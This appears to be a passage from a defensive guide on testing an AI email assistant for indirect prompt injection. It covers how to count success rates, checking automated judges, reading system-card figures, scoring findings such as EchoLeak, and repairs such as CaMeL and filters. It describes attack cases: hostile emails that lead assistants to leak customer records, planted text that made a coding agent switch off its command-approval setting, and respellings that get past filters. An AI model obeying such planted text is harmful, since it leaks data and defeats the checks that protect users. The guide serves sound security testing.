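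General coding assistants can do some of this work without a special tool. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks based on them, raising success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent. The firm's tester doesn't have the supplier's code, so the gain would probably be smaller. A coding assistant can still work from the supplier's documentation and the responses seen so far.

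In a week, the tester might use software to try many approaches on the mailbox path, then work by hand on the most promising few. A person is more likely than software to notice that the firm's salespeople always reply to complaints about late deliveries, and to write the test email as one of those complaints.

### What counts as a try and what counts as a success

Testers have some freedom in choosing both the numerator and the denominator of a success rate. In the competition, participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided 8,648 successes by 271,588 attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 percent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would have given 12.8 percent. Both rates are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which denominator was used could misjudge the result by a factor of four.

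For the firm, a sensible unit to count is one hostile email followed by one ordinary request in a fresh session. The tester should count emails sent while developing an attack separately, as a record of the effort involved. If the tester tries forty drafts and picks the one that worked, that draft's success so far is partly luck. Sending the finished version again, with requests not used during development, gives a fairer success rate.

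The definition of success needs as much care, because counting replies, tool calls or outgoing mail can give different results. Suppose the tester sends 300 emails asking for invented customer records. In 24 cases the assistant's reply says that it will send the record, and in 15 it calls the mail tool. The mail system stops 12 of those 15 messages, so the record reaches the tester's address in 3 cases. The success rate is 8, 5 or 1 percent, depending on which event the tester counts. The report should give both the 5 percent figure, which measures how well the model resists the attacks, and the 1 percent figure, which measures how often an attacker would get a record. The 8 percent figure is of little use to the firm except as a clue for writing better attacks.

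Some published rates include only attacks that also stay hidden. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the checks on its final reply, so its published rate was 8.5 percent. A firm should normally use the higher number, because a customer list sent to an attacker is still lost if the assistant mentions sending it.

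### A separate rate for each goal

CAISI's experiment included five attack goals, with an average success rate of 57 percent. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and sending a ransom demand. Some succeeded far more often than the average and others far less. Running the malicious program was both easy to trigger and very damaging, which the average doesn't show. The tester could also change the average by adding a few more harmless goals.

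The firm's tester should therefore report a rate for each row of the path table, not an overall average. If the assistant shows false payment details in 30 percent of tries and leaks a customer record in none, a combined rate of 15 percent describes neither problem.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent when an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. This measure is more realistic where an attacker can keep sending emails at no cost. Some attacks must have had a much lower chance of success than others, because if every attack had a 57 percent chance on each try, 25 tries would make success practically certain.

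To measure what a persistent attacker can do, a tester has to make repeated tries and count the results, because the average success rate for a single try doesn't determine the rate over many tries. Hofer and colleagues compared general-purpose TAP attacks with ones tailored to a single task, and both succeeded in about 4.6 percent of attempts on GPT-5. The general-purpose attacks succeeded at least once on about 30 percent of the combinations, but the tailored ones did so on only about 14 percent, because their successes were concentrated on fewer targets.

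### When nothing gets through

If the tester sends 300 hostile emails on the mailbox path and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. An attack that works once in a thousand tries would probably fail all 300 times.

What the test can supply is an upper limit. Call the chance that one try succeeds *p*. If the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For 300 tries:

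(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If an attack's true success rate were higher than 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. When every try fails, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives roughly this upper limit on the success rate.

Even a 1 percent success rate matters, because the attacker can try more than once. At that rate, the chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so the attacker has about an 18 percent chance of at least one success. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of test.

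| Tries with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 20 tries succeeds, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The last column shows the risk that the test has not ruled out, and the real risk may be much lower. But the sales director can learn almost nothing from ten tries without a success. To show that an attacker with 20 tries has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 6,000 tries without a success. Where the potential harm is severe, it is usually better to spend the money on a deterministic control and test that.

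If some emails succeed, the report should also give a range. Three successes in 300 independent tries give an estimate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Chance alone could easily explain a drop to one success in 300 on a retest, even though the measured rate would fall by two-thirds.

These limits apply only to attackers about as skilled as the tester, no matter how many emails the tester sends. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

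### Why reworded copies don't count as separate tries

The calculation assumes the tries are independent, meaning the outcome of one gives no information about the next. Automated tools often violate this assumption, because the easiest way to produce 300 attacks is to write ten and reword each thirty times.

Suppose all thirty versions of one attack falsely claim that the user's task is finished and that a new one has begun. If the model has learned to ignore that trick, all thirty will probably fail, and the tester will have learned about only one trick. If the thirty versions in every family always succeeded or failed together, the 300 tries would give only as much information as ten, and the upper limit would be 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

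Real cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians who work with grouped data estimate the effective number of tries as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of tries, *m* is the number of copies in each group and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 tries, groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 19, and the upper limit is about 14 percent. Testers can't measure the correlation from a test with no successes, so it is best to report both the number of distinct attacks and the number of tries, with the upper limit for each.

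Dziemian and colleagues treated 63 successful attacks from the competition as a single template because they differed so little. The template presented the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel. One participant contributed all 63 attacks, and the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A count of successful attacks would include this one template 63 times.

He et al. (November 2026) examined what happens when a developer uses such a collection to build a defence. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 training tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist one collection or the other, and attacked those copies with three methods that neither collection included.

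Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four combinations of two models and two training methods. With one training method, the strongest of the three new attacks succeeded on 47.5 percent of test tasks against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5 percent against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues think the likely reason is that both programs kept rewording a few successful strategies. To check, they used a language model to extract the strategies from each collection and measured how well those strategies explained a set of attacks new to both programs. As the collections grew, the explanations soon stopped improving. Their own program, PIPETTE, is rewarded for finding strategies that aren't already in its collection, and its explanations kept improving for longer.

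This evidence is thinner than the headline percentages suggest. The test had only 40 tasks, so 47.5 against 27.5 percent means 19 tasks against 11, and the other three comparisons differed by one or two tasks. Rewording is a reasonable explanation, but He and colleagues didn't isolate its effect from other differences between the two programs. Still, the finding gives a buyer good reason to be unimpressed when a supplier advertises that it trained its filter on millions of attacks, and to ask how many different kinds of attack there were.

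The firm's tester can apply the same thinking when limited to 300 emails. Starting with many kinds of attack, each tried a few times, is better than sending one email 300 times. The attacks can differ in how they try to redirect the model, for example by imitating an administrator, presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, or disguising it as a routine note in a customer's file. Once an attack works, the tester can repeat it to find out how often it succeeds.

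### Mistakes by automated judges

Reading thousands of replies is tedious, so testers often use another language model to judge which attacks succeeded. These models make mistakes, which matter most when few attacks succeed.

Hofer and colleagues could check their judge, because AgentDojo examines the simulated environment afterwards to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how far the agent seemed to comply with the attack in its first response. It missed no real successes but reported many that hadn't happened. Of the successes it reported, 52 percent were real on the small Qwen model and only 29 percent on GPT-5.

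The judge was nonetheless right about GPT-5 in 86 percent of cases overall, because most attacks failed and the judge usually recognised a failure. Together, the figures imply that for every 100 attacks it reported about 20 successes, of which about 6 were real. A tester who relied on it would have reported more than three times the true success rate. A firm might then pay to repair something that wasn't broken, or the supplier might find the false reports and dismiss the whole test. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, one scoring method produced 18 reported successes, and checking confirmed none of them.

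On most paths, the tester can avoid the problem by checking the sink instead. That doesn't work when the harm is in the text itself, such as false payment details in an answer. If the details are invented, searching for the exact account number will find most cases. For anything vaguer, a person should read every success the judge reports, as Nasr and colleagues did, and a random sample of the failures. The upper-limit calculation applies here too. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen failures and finds no missed success, then probably fewer than 1 in 100 of the reported failures are missed successes.

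### Whether the assistant still does its job

An attack success rate means little unless the report also shows how much ordinary work the assistant completes. An assistant that refuses to read email would have an attack success rate of zero, and less extreme cases of such refusal are common.

In the study by He and colleagues, the strongest new attack worked on only 15 percent of test tasks against one trained version of Llama-8B, the best result for that model in the comparison. But that version also completed only 15 percent of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40 percent before the training. He and colleagues suggest that such models learn to stop whenever outside text contains something phrased as a command. Hofer and colleagues suspect a related problem with Gemma, a small open model that resisted attacks better than Qwen but was worse at its tasks. They think it may have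 been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions properly.

The firm is especially exposed to this because customers' emails are full of legitimate requests. "Please send me the new price list" is an instruction from an outsider, and the sales team wants the assistant to notice it. The tester could write 100 ordinary requests based on real work and run them three times: with the safeguards off, with them on, and with them on and a hostile email in the inbox. Comparing the first two runs shows how much the safeguards interfere with ordinary work. The third shows whether an outsider can stop the assistant from working by sending a suspicious email, which would be a finding even if no data left the firm.

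### Reading a model maker's figures

A firm may hope to save money by relying on the test results in a system card, the document a model maker publishes at release to describe the model's abilities and risks. These cards have become more informative, but each figure depends on conditions that people often omit when they quote it.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the attack success rate depends on the test conditions. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

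Later models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's June 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol also shows differences between routes. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that the model scored a perfect 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors, but 0.910 for those through function calling, the general way models use tools. Newer models have followed, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection. The relevant card is the one for the model the firm's supplier runs, which may not be the newest.

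A customer can reasonably use these figures to compare models given the same test under the same conditions. The fall from 5.5 to 2.0 percent is good evidence that Opus 5 resists that kind of attack better than its predecessor, and a firm choosing between suppliers should give it some weight. A firm can also rule out a model if its card shows a high rate on the route the firm intends to use.

The firm can't use these figures as the success rate on its mailbox path. The maker tested its model with particular tools and instructions, and the supplier will have chosen others. The supplier may also have left out the safeguards that were running in the maker's test, or added its own. Even the result of zero successes in 129 scenarios leaves an upper limit of about 2.3 percent on the success rate if each scenario counts as one independent try, and that limit applies only to attacks like the maker's.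 The firm also can't divide the 2.0 percent by 15 to get a rate for each email, because attacks may succeed almost every time in some scenarios and never in others.

The firm should ask its supplier which model version the assistant uses, which of the model maker's safeguards are turned on, and whether anyone has tested the finished product with attacks written for it. If the supplier gives a number for the test results, it should also be able to say how many attempts and how many kinds of attack that number is based on.

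## Rating the findings, repairing them and retesting

In the earlier example of 300 hostile emails, three invented customer records got past the mail system. Suppose all three went to an address that had already exchanged mail with the test employee, so the firm's hold on new recipients didn't apply. The tester has to write up the finding so that the firm can rate it, repair it and check the repair.

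### What a usable finding contains

Like an entry in the risk register, a finding should describe a single attack path. It should also name the boundary that failed, so that the firm knows what to repair.

| Field | Finding for the mailbox path |
|---|---|
| Source | Incoming email, which anyone can send |
| Sink | Email to an outside address the employee has dealt with before |
| Boundary that failed | The mail rule exempts known contacts |
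| Permissions used | One salesperson's own: read 240 customer records, send mail in their name |
| Success rate | A record left in 3 of 300 tries (1%), and the assistant tried to send one in 15 (5%), using 20 distinct attacks |
| Consequence | A stranger receives customer records, at worst all 240 |
| Evidence | The hostile emails, the tool-call and mail logs, and the marked records that arrived |
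| Versions | Model, product, standing instructions, tools, filter settings and mail rule, with dates |

OWASP also asks for the steps to reproduce each finding. For this finding, the steps include the harmless first exchange that made the tester a known contact, because the attack fails without it.

The firm's own logs may not supply enough evidence. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a hostile email led the tool to send data from a Gmail inbox to an outside site. The request came from the supplier's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the firm's monitoring might have any trace of it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. When data leaves this way, the tester needs the supplier's logs or a record from the server that received the data.

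### EchoLeak and its two scores

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a set of ratings into a score from 0 to 10. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier, illustrates how this works for prompt injection.

In January 2025, Aim Security privately told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak a company's internal data. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without opening it or clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the full fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June and knew of no attacks on customers. Later, it reportedly added an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts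 and began removing some links and images from incoming content.

The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists two CVSS scores for it, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

Microsoft and NVD agree on six of the eight ratings that make up each score. Both find that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, with little complexity, without an account and without any action by the victim. Both also rate the loss of confidentiality as high and find no loss of availability. They disagree on integrity, where Microsoft finds a small loss and NVD finds none, and on scope, because only Microsoft finds that the harm spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw. Under the CVSS formula, changing the scope alone would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and Microsoft's integrity rating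 accounts for the rest of the difference.

Scope is hard to judge for a confused deputy. Copilot had permission to read the files it leaked, which supports NVD's rating. But the files belonged to other services and the attacker had no right to them, which supports Microsoft's. CVSS 4.0 replaced scope with separate impact ratings for the flawed system and for other systems, which should make such disagreements easier to see.

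The rating for user action is also debatable, since the attack did nothing until an employee asked Copilot something. Changing it from "none" to "required" would lower the scores to 8.2 and 6.5. Sensible assessors could therefore score the same flaw anywhere from 6.5 to 9.3, so a report should always print the individual ratings next to the score.

### Where CVSS fits badly, and what AIVSS adds

CVSS has no rating for how often an attack works. The closest metric is attack complexity, which has only two values. "Low" means roughly that the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, and "high" means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The attack the firm found works one time in a hundred, partly by chance, but the attacker can easily send another email. With NVD's other ratings for EchoLeak, it would score 7.5 if the tester chose "low" and 5.9 if they chose "high".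 The tester would have the same two options for an attack that worked 80 percent of the time.

There is also no rating for autonomy, so an assistant that sends email without being asked can score the same as one that waits for a person's approval.

A CVE record normally lists the affected versions so that customers can check whether they have one. EchoLeak's record has a dash in that field because Microsoft hosts the only copy, so customers can't use the record to tell whether a later change to the model has brought the flaw back. Automated forecasts can also mislead. In November 2026, eighteen months after the fix, the forecast shown with the record still gave a 7 percent chance of exploitation, higher than for 94 percent of other vulnerabilities.

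OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) addresses part of this. Its 2025 draft combines a CVSS score with a second score for features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability. These features belong to the assistant more than to any one flaw, so the second score would probably raise the ratings of all the findings on the firm's assistant by similar amounts and barely change their order. It should be more useful to an organisation deciding which of its thirty assistants to repair first.

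The firm should include a CVSS score because its ticketing system and its supplier will probably need one. It should still set its own priorities as it did in the risk register, by the consequence of each finding and which boundaries are missing.

### Flaws that never get a CVE

Some researchers complain that companies paid them bounties for reporting prompt injection flaws in coding agents but published no CVE or advisory. Customers who follow CVE announcements would never have heard of these flaws.

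Microsoft issued a CVE for EchoLeak, marked as affecting an exclusively hosted service, even though it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers. That weakens the argument a vendor can make that such a fix renders an advisory pointless. The argument is even weaker for coding agents, many of which run on customers' own machines, where an old version can stay in use for months.

It seems reasonable to expect a vendor to publish an advisory whenever a safeguard outside the model fails or customers need to change something. Vendors have already published some flaws of the first kind. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, where planted text led the coding agent to switch off the setting that made it ask before running commands. The argument against issuing a CVE for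 every successful wording has some force, because obeying planted text is a known property of the models in all such products, and customers would be flooded with notices.

An assessor should ask the supplier what injection reports it has received and how it fixed them, rather than take a clean CVE record as evidence that the product is safe.

### Repairs, from most to least dependable

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) offers a principle for judging repairs. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Some repairs achieve this for a given path, while others only make the harmful action less likely.

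The most dependable repair is to remove a tool or a source. If the assistant has no way to send email, an injected instruction can't make it send any. If text from the contact form never enters the records that the assistant searches, nobody can attack the assistant through the form. The firm loses a feature with each removal, so it helps to check how often staff use it.

The next repair is to lower the assistant's permissions to those of the least trusted author whose text it is reading, a principle David C takes from Willison and Bista. The full version would probably be too restrictive for the firm, but a milder one would let the assistant open only the sender's record. A hijacked assistant could then leak only that customer's details. This relies on knowing who the sender is, and email addresses can be forged.

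The firm can also block outgoing channels, including mail, web addresses and images. Microsoft (2025) lists deterministic blocking among its defences, but only for known methods of data theft. One unsafe entry in a list of permitted destinations can leave a channel open, as Salesforce found with its expired domain. Blocking also doesn't prevent false answers from appearing on an employee's screen.

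Human approval is less dependable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that approving an email assistant's actions is a light burden on a desktop computer but a heavy one through a voice interface. Even a careful user could miss data hidden in a draft as invisible characters. They also warn against exempting mail to colleagues, because an attacker may want to send a colleague a fraudulent request. Approval is also useless if the agent can change the setting that requires it, as the Copilot coding flaw shows.

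Marking or filtering the incoming text comes last, because it depends on a model or a classifier making the right judgement every time.

### Designs that limit what planted text can do

Developers can build some of these limits into the assistant itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
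|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside content |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text | Change what a planned email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about their own document |
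| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Tamper with whatever the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a full program, which ordinary software then runs | The same, within the steps of the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Plant text in the data that remains |

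The assessor has to compare the last column with the harm they are worried about. For example, map-reduce would stop a hostile CV from affecting other candidates, but the dishonest candidate could still improve their own score, which was their only aim. An action selector would resist nearly every attack in the firm's inbox, but it couldn't summarise an email.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, developed at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, is the best-known example of code then execute. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a salesperson asks the firm's assistant to answer the latest email from a customer, Harper Ltd, and include the customer's current balance. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the question, look up Harper's balance, draft a reply and send it to Harper. A quarantined model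 with no tools extracts the question and drafts the reply. The privileged model never sees the email, so text planted there can't add a step such as "search for all other customers".

Planted text can still affect the draft, so CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the data against a policy. The firm's policy could allow data from a customer's record to go only to that customer. The program would then stop before sending Harper's balance anywhere else, whatever the quarantined model had written.

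This protection is strong but expensive. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one, in which a program had six rounds to improve each attack, with only success or failure as feedback. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to hijack, so the differences between defences are clearer.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
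|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (restricts tool calls to the task) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all five models tested, no attack succeeded against CaMeL more than 1.8 percent of the time, but CaMeL lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points. Those drops are large enough to be meaningful even though there were only 57 such tasks, too few for small differences to mean much.

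Newer models lose less. On a different set of tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 points across five models, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL has to commit to a program in advance. An ordinary assistant that finds something unexpected in an email can look up another file, while CaMeL can take only the steps its program allows for.

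They also found that when several agents worked together, each protected by CaMeL, one agent could pass text from a database to the next as part of its instructions. The second agent then treated that text as trusted and emailed private data to an outsider. In their larger test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and every remaining success had this cause. Sending data between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero. A buyer whose supplier advertises CaMeL should therefore ask whether the assistant uses more than one agent.

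Progent seems to offer the better tradeoff in the table, but how much it lowers task completion depends heavily on the work. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7 to 6.7 percent. A firm should try any of these designs on its own staff's requests before choosing one.

The invented firm can't add CaMeL anyway, because only its supplier could rebuild the software that runs the agent's tool calls, which CaMeL requires, according to Kashyap and colleagues. Their system, Argus, attaches to an existing agent on a Linux computer and stops operations that don't fit the user's request. It stopped between 61 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the model, and kept at least 96.8 percent of the agent's usefulness. Argus is therefore an option for coding agents on a company's own machines, though some attacks may still get through.

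### The case for filters

Filters rank last among the repairs, but there is a good case for having one. A firm can add one in days without rebuilding anything. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that a filter built on GPT-4.1 reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 54.5 percent to zero. With Copilot, it also helps to filter mail before delivery. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search system indexes hidden text in an email, which makes it available to Copilot later. If Defender blocks the email, the text is never indexed. A filter's alerts would also give the firm some evidence of how many people are trying to attack it, which was the biggest gap in its risk estimate.

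However, *PromptArmor* reports its zero against a fixed list of attacks. PIGuard also scored zero on such a list, but the adaptive attack then beat it 28 percent of the time. Kashyap and colleagues cite a study in which simple respelling got attacks past commercial filters, in some cases every time, while the model still understood them. Filters also mistakenly remove harmless content that the assistant needs. This is partly why GPT-4o-mini, when protected by PIGuard, failed about a third of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

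Filters do worst when employees ask the assistant to do whatever a web page or message says. Ma and colleagues separated these open-ended requests from ones that specify everything, such as a change to a stated address. PIGuard let through 54 percent of adaptive attacks on the open-ended requests, though there were only 24 such cases, and 17 percent on the fully specified ones. When the user has already asked the assistant to follow the page or message, planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. Telling staff not to make such requests is free and probably more useful than some products.

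Microsoft recommends layering probabilistic and deterministic safeguards. This is sensible as long as nobody uses a probabilistic filter as a reason to leave a dangerous sink open.

### When a result is a failure

OWASP doesn't set an attack success rate that counts as a pass. Under its criterion, a test fails if the harm is unacceptably severe given how likely someone is to attempt the attack. A test can therefore pass even if a harmless attack works every time. The firm's finding fails at a success rate of 1 percent because anyone can send the email and the result could be the loss of 240 customers' records.

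This leaves a lot to judgement, and people tend to judge more leniently once they know the result, so the firm should write down its pass criteria before the test. For customer records, the criterion could be that none leaves by any route. For false payment details, where no deterministic control is available, the sales director might tolerate a low rate of successful attacks if staff always confirm new bank details by phone.

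Some systems should fail the assessment before testing, because they can't tolerate the residual risk that David C describes. Suppose someone at the firm proposes letting the assistant read emailed invoices and update suppliers' bank details by itself. An outsider would control what the invoices contain, and a successful attack would send money to a criminal. The firm couldn't remove the dangerous step, changing the bank details, without losing what makes the assistant useful. It should refuse the proposal, or have the assistant fill in a form that a person checks by phoning the supplier.

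### The firm's repair, retest and acceptance

If the firm repaired this finding by holding all the assistant's outgoing external mail for approval, including mail to known contacts, whoever checked the queue would soon be approving messages out of habit, because the sales team writes to customers all day.

The firm decides instead to remove the assistant's permission to send mail. In the administrator settings, it allows the assistant to save drafts, which employees then read and send themselves. This adds a few seconds per message, but it closes five of the seven paths in the original table: the four that end in mail to an outside address and the one that ends in mail to colleagues.

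In the retest, the tester first openly asks the assistant to send messages to a new address, a known contact, an outsider in the blind-copy field and a colleague. None goes out. A few tries are enough because the control is deterministic. The tester then sends another 300 hostile emails, including the ones that worked before and new variations on them. Again nothing goes out, but 9 of the emails cause the assistant to save a draft containing a customer record that nobody asked for. An employee in a hurry might send one of these drafts.

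The sales director, who owns the risk, has to accept or refuse it. The signed entry might read:

> I accept the risk that an employee sends a draft containing customer data or false information planted by an outsider. In the retest, 9 of 300 hostile emails produced a draft containing customer data. At worst, we could leak the 240 records that one salesperson can open. The assistant may search customer records until 30 June 2027. This acceptance ends sooner if the assistant regains permission to send mail, or if its model, tools, sources or memory change.

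The signed acceptance doesn't cover data stolen through web addresses or false answers shown on screen. Each needs its own finding and decision. The acceptance has an expiry date because, without one, it tends to stay in force after the people who understood it have left.

### When to test again

A repair for one flaw often leaves related ones. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar weakness in Copilot before EchoLeak, in which a phishing email led Copilot to put inbox data into a link. It was reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. In October 2025, after the EchoLeak fix, GCVE (2025) recorded another information disclosure flaw in Copilot. A retest that only repeats the original email would miss variations like these.

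OWASP advises running the tests regularly, and at least before deployment, with a fresh look at the choice of attacks each time. The firm should also retest after particular changes, though it rarely has to repeat everything:

- If the supplier changes the model, its standing instructions or a filter, the tester repeats the hostile emails and the ordinary tasks.
- If the assistant gains a tool, a permitted web address or wider access, the tester checks what a hijacked assistant could do with it, then attacks the new path.
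- If it gains a source of text or a memory, the tester adds the new paths to the table and tests them.
- If someone changes the mail rules or permissions, the tester repeats the direct checks on those controls.
- After an incident, or news of an attack on a similar product, the tester tries that kind of attack on every path it could use.

A silent model update is the hardest of these changes to notice. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers with no action from customers, and a supplier can replace a model in the same way. The firm can ask for notice, but it should also run the same 100 hostile emails and 100 ordinary tasks every week on a test account. A jump from 5 successful attacks to 20 would almost certainly mean something had changed, while a rise from 5 to 7 could easily be chance. The firm should also investigate a sudden fall, because the assistant may have stopped reading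 some of its mail. The weekly run should include one harmless request to send a message, which should fail. If the message arrives, the assistant has regained its permission to send, and the sales director's acceptance has ended.

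## What standards and laws ask for, and what they leave out

The firm chose to test its assistant, but the standards and laws that apply to it may also have required a test. A customer may also want to know whether a certificate the firm already holds covers the assistant. When reading a standard or law, it helps to check whether it mentions indirect prompt injection, requires a test, explains how to test for this attack, sets a pass mark, and is binding on anyone.

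Some of the documents are general security rules. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, SP 800-115, describes the ordinary penetration test. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard, which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the UK's version of it cover nearly every organisation that holds personal data.

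Other standards and laws deal specifically with AI. NIST's AI 600-1 (2024) lists the risks of generative AI and suggested responses, and its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems. NIST is also working on the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and on control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001 for managing AI. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223 and has since turned them into a full European standard, EN 304 223. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the security of high-risk systems.

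| Document | Names indirect prompt injection? | Requires a test? | Explains how to test for it? | Sets a pass mark? | Binds anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | No | No, it is guidance | No, only for ordinary flaws | No | No |
| PCI DSS | No, but covers injection flaws in general | Yes, every year | No, only for ordinary flaws | Partly: repair and retest | Businesses that handle card data, by contract |
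| ISO/IEC 27001 | No | Only in general terms | No | The organisation sets its own | By choice or contract |
| DORA | No | Yes | No, though it regulates testing closely | No | EU financial firms |
| GDPR | No | Yes, in general terms | No | No | Nearly everyone with personal data |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Yes | Recommends one | No | No | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Names prompt injection | Suggests one | No | No | No |
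| NIST overlays for assistants and agents | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Only in general terms | No | The organisation sets its own | By choice or contract |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, in its introduction | Yes, before deployment | No | No | By choice or contract |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | No | Describes attacks, not tests | No | No |
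| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | No | Yes | No | The provider sets its own | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

Every document that names the attack is voluntary, and none of the three laws names it.

### How far the general rules reach

PCI DSS comes closest to covering the whole job. Version 4.0.1 requires internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. Application tests must look for a list of common flaws, including SQL injection and other "injection-type flaws". A tester could reasonably read that phrase as covering prompt injection, although whoever wrote it was probably thinking of database queries. The business must then correct exploitable flaws, based on its own assessment of the risk each poses, and test again. But these requirements apply only to systems that handle card data or could affect its security. If the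 firm's customers never email their card numbers, its assistant may well fall outside the standard.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers more systems but requires less of each. An organisation defines a scope, assesses the risks to the information inside it, then chooses controls and justifies its choices. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it makes a significant change. One control it can choose is security testing before it accepts a new system, but the standard doesn't explicitly require a penetration test. An assistant that searches customer records is inside any scope that includes those records. However, the organisation writes its own list of risks, and the certificate shows only that it manages that list properly.

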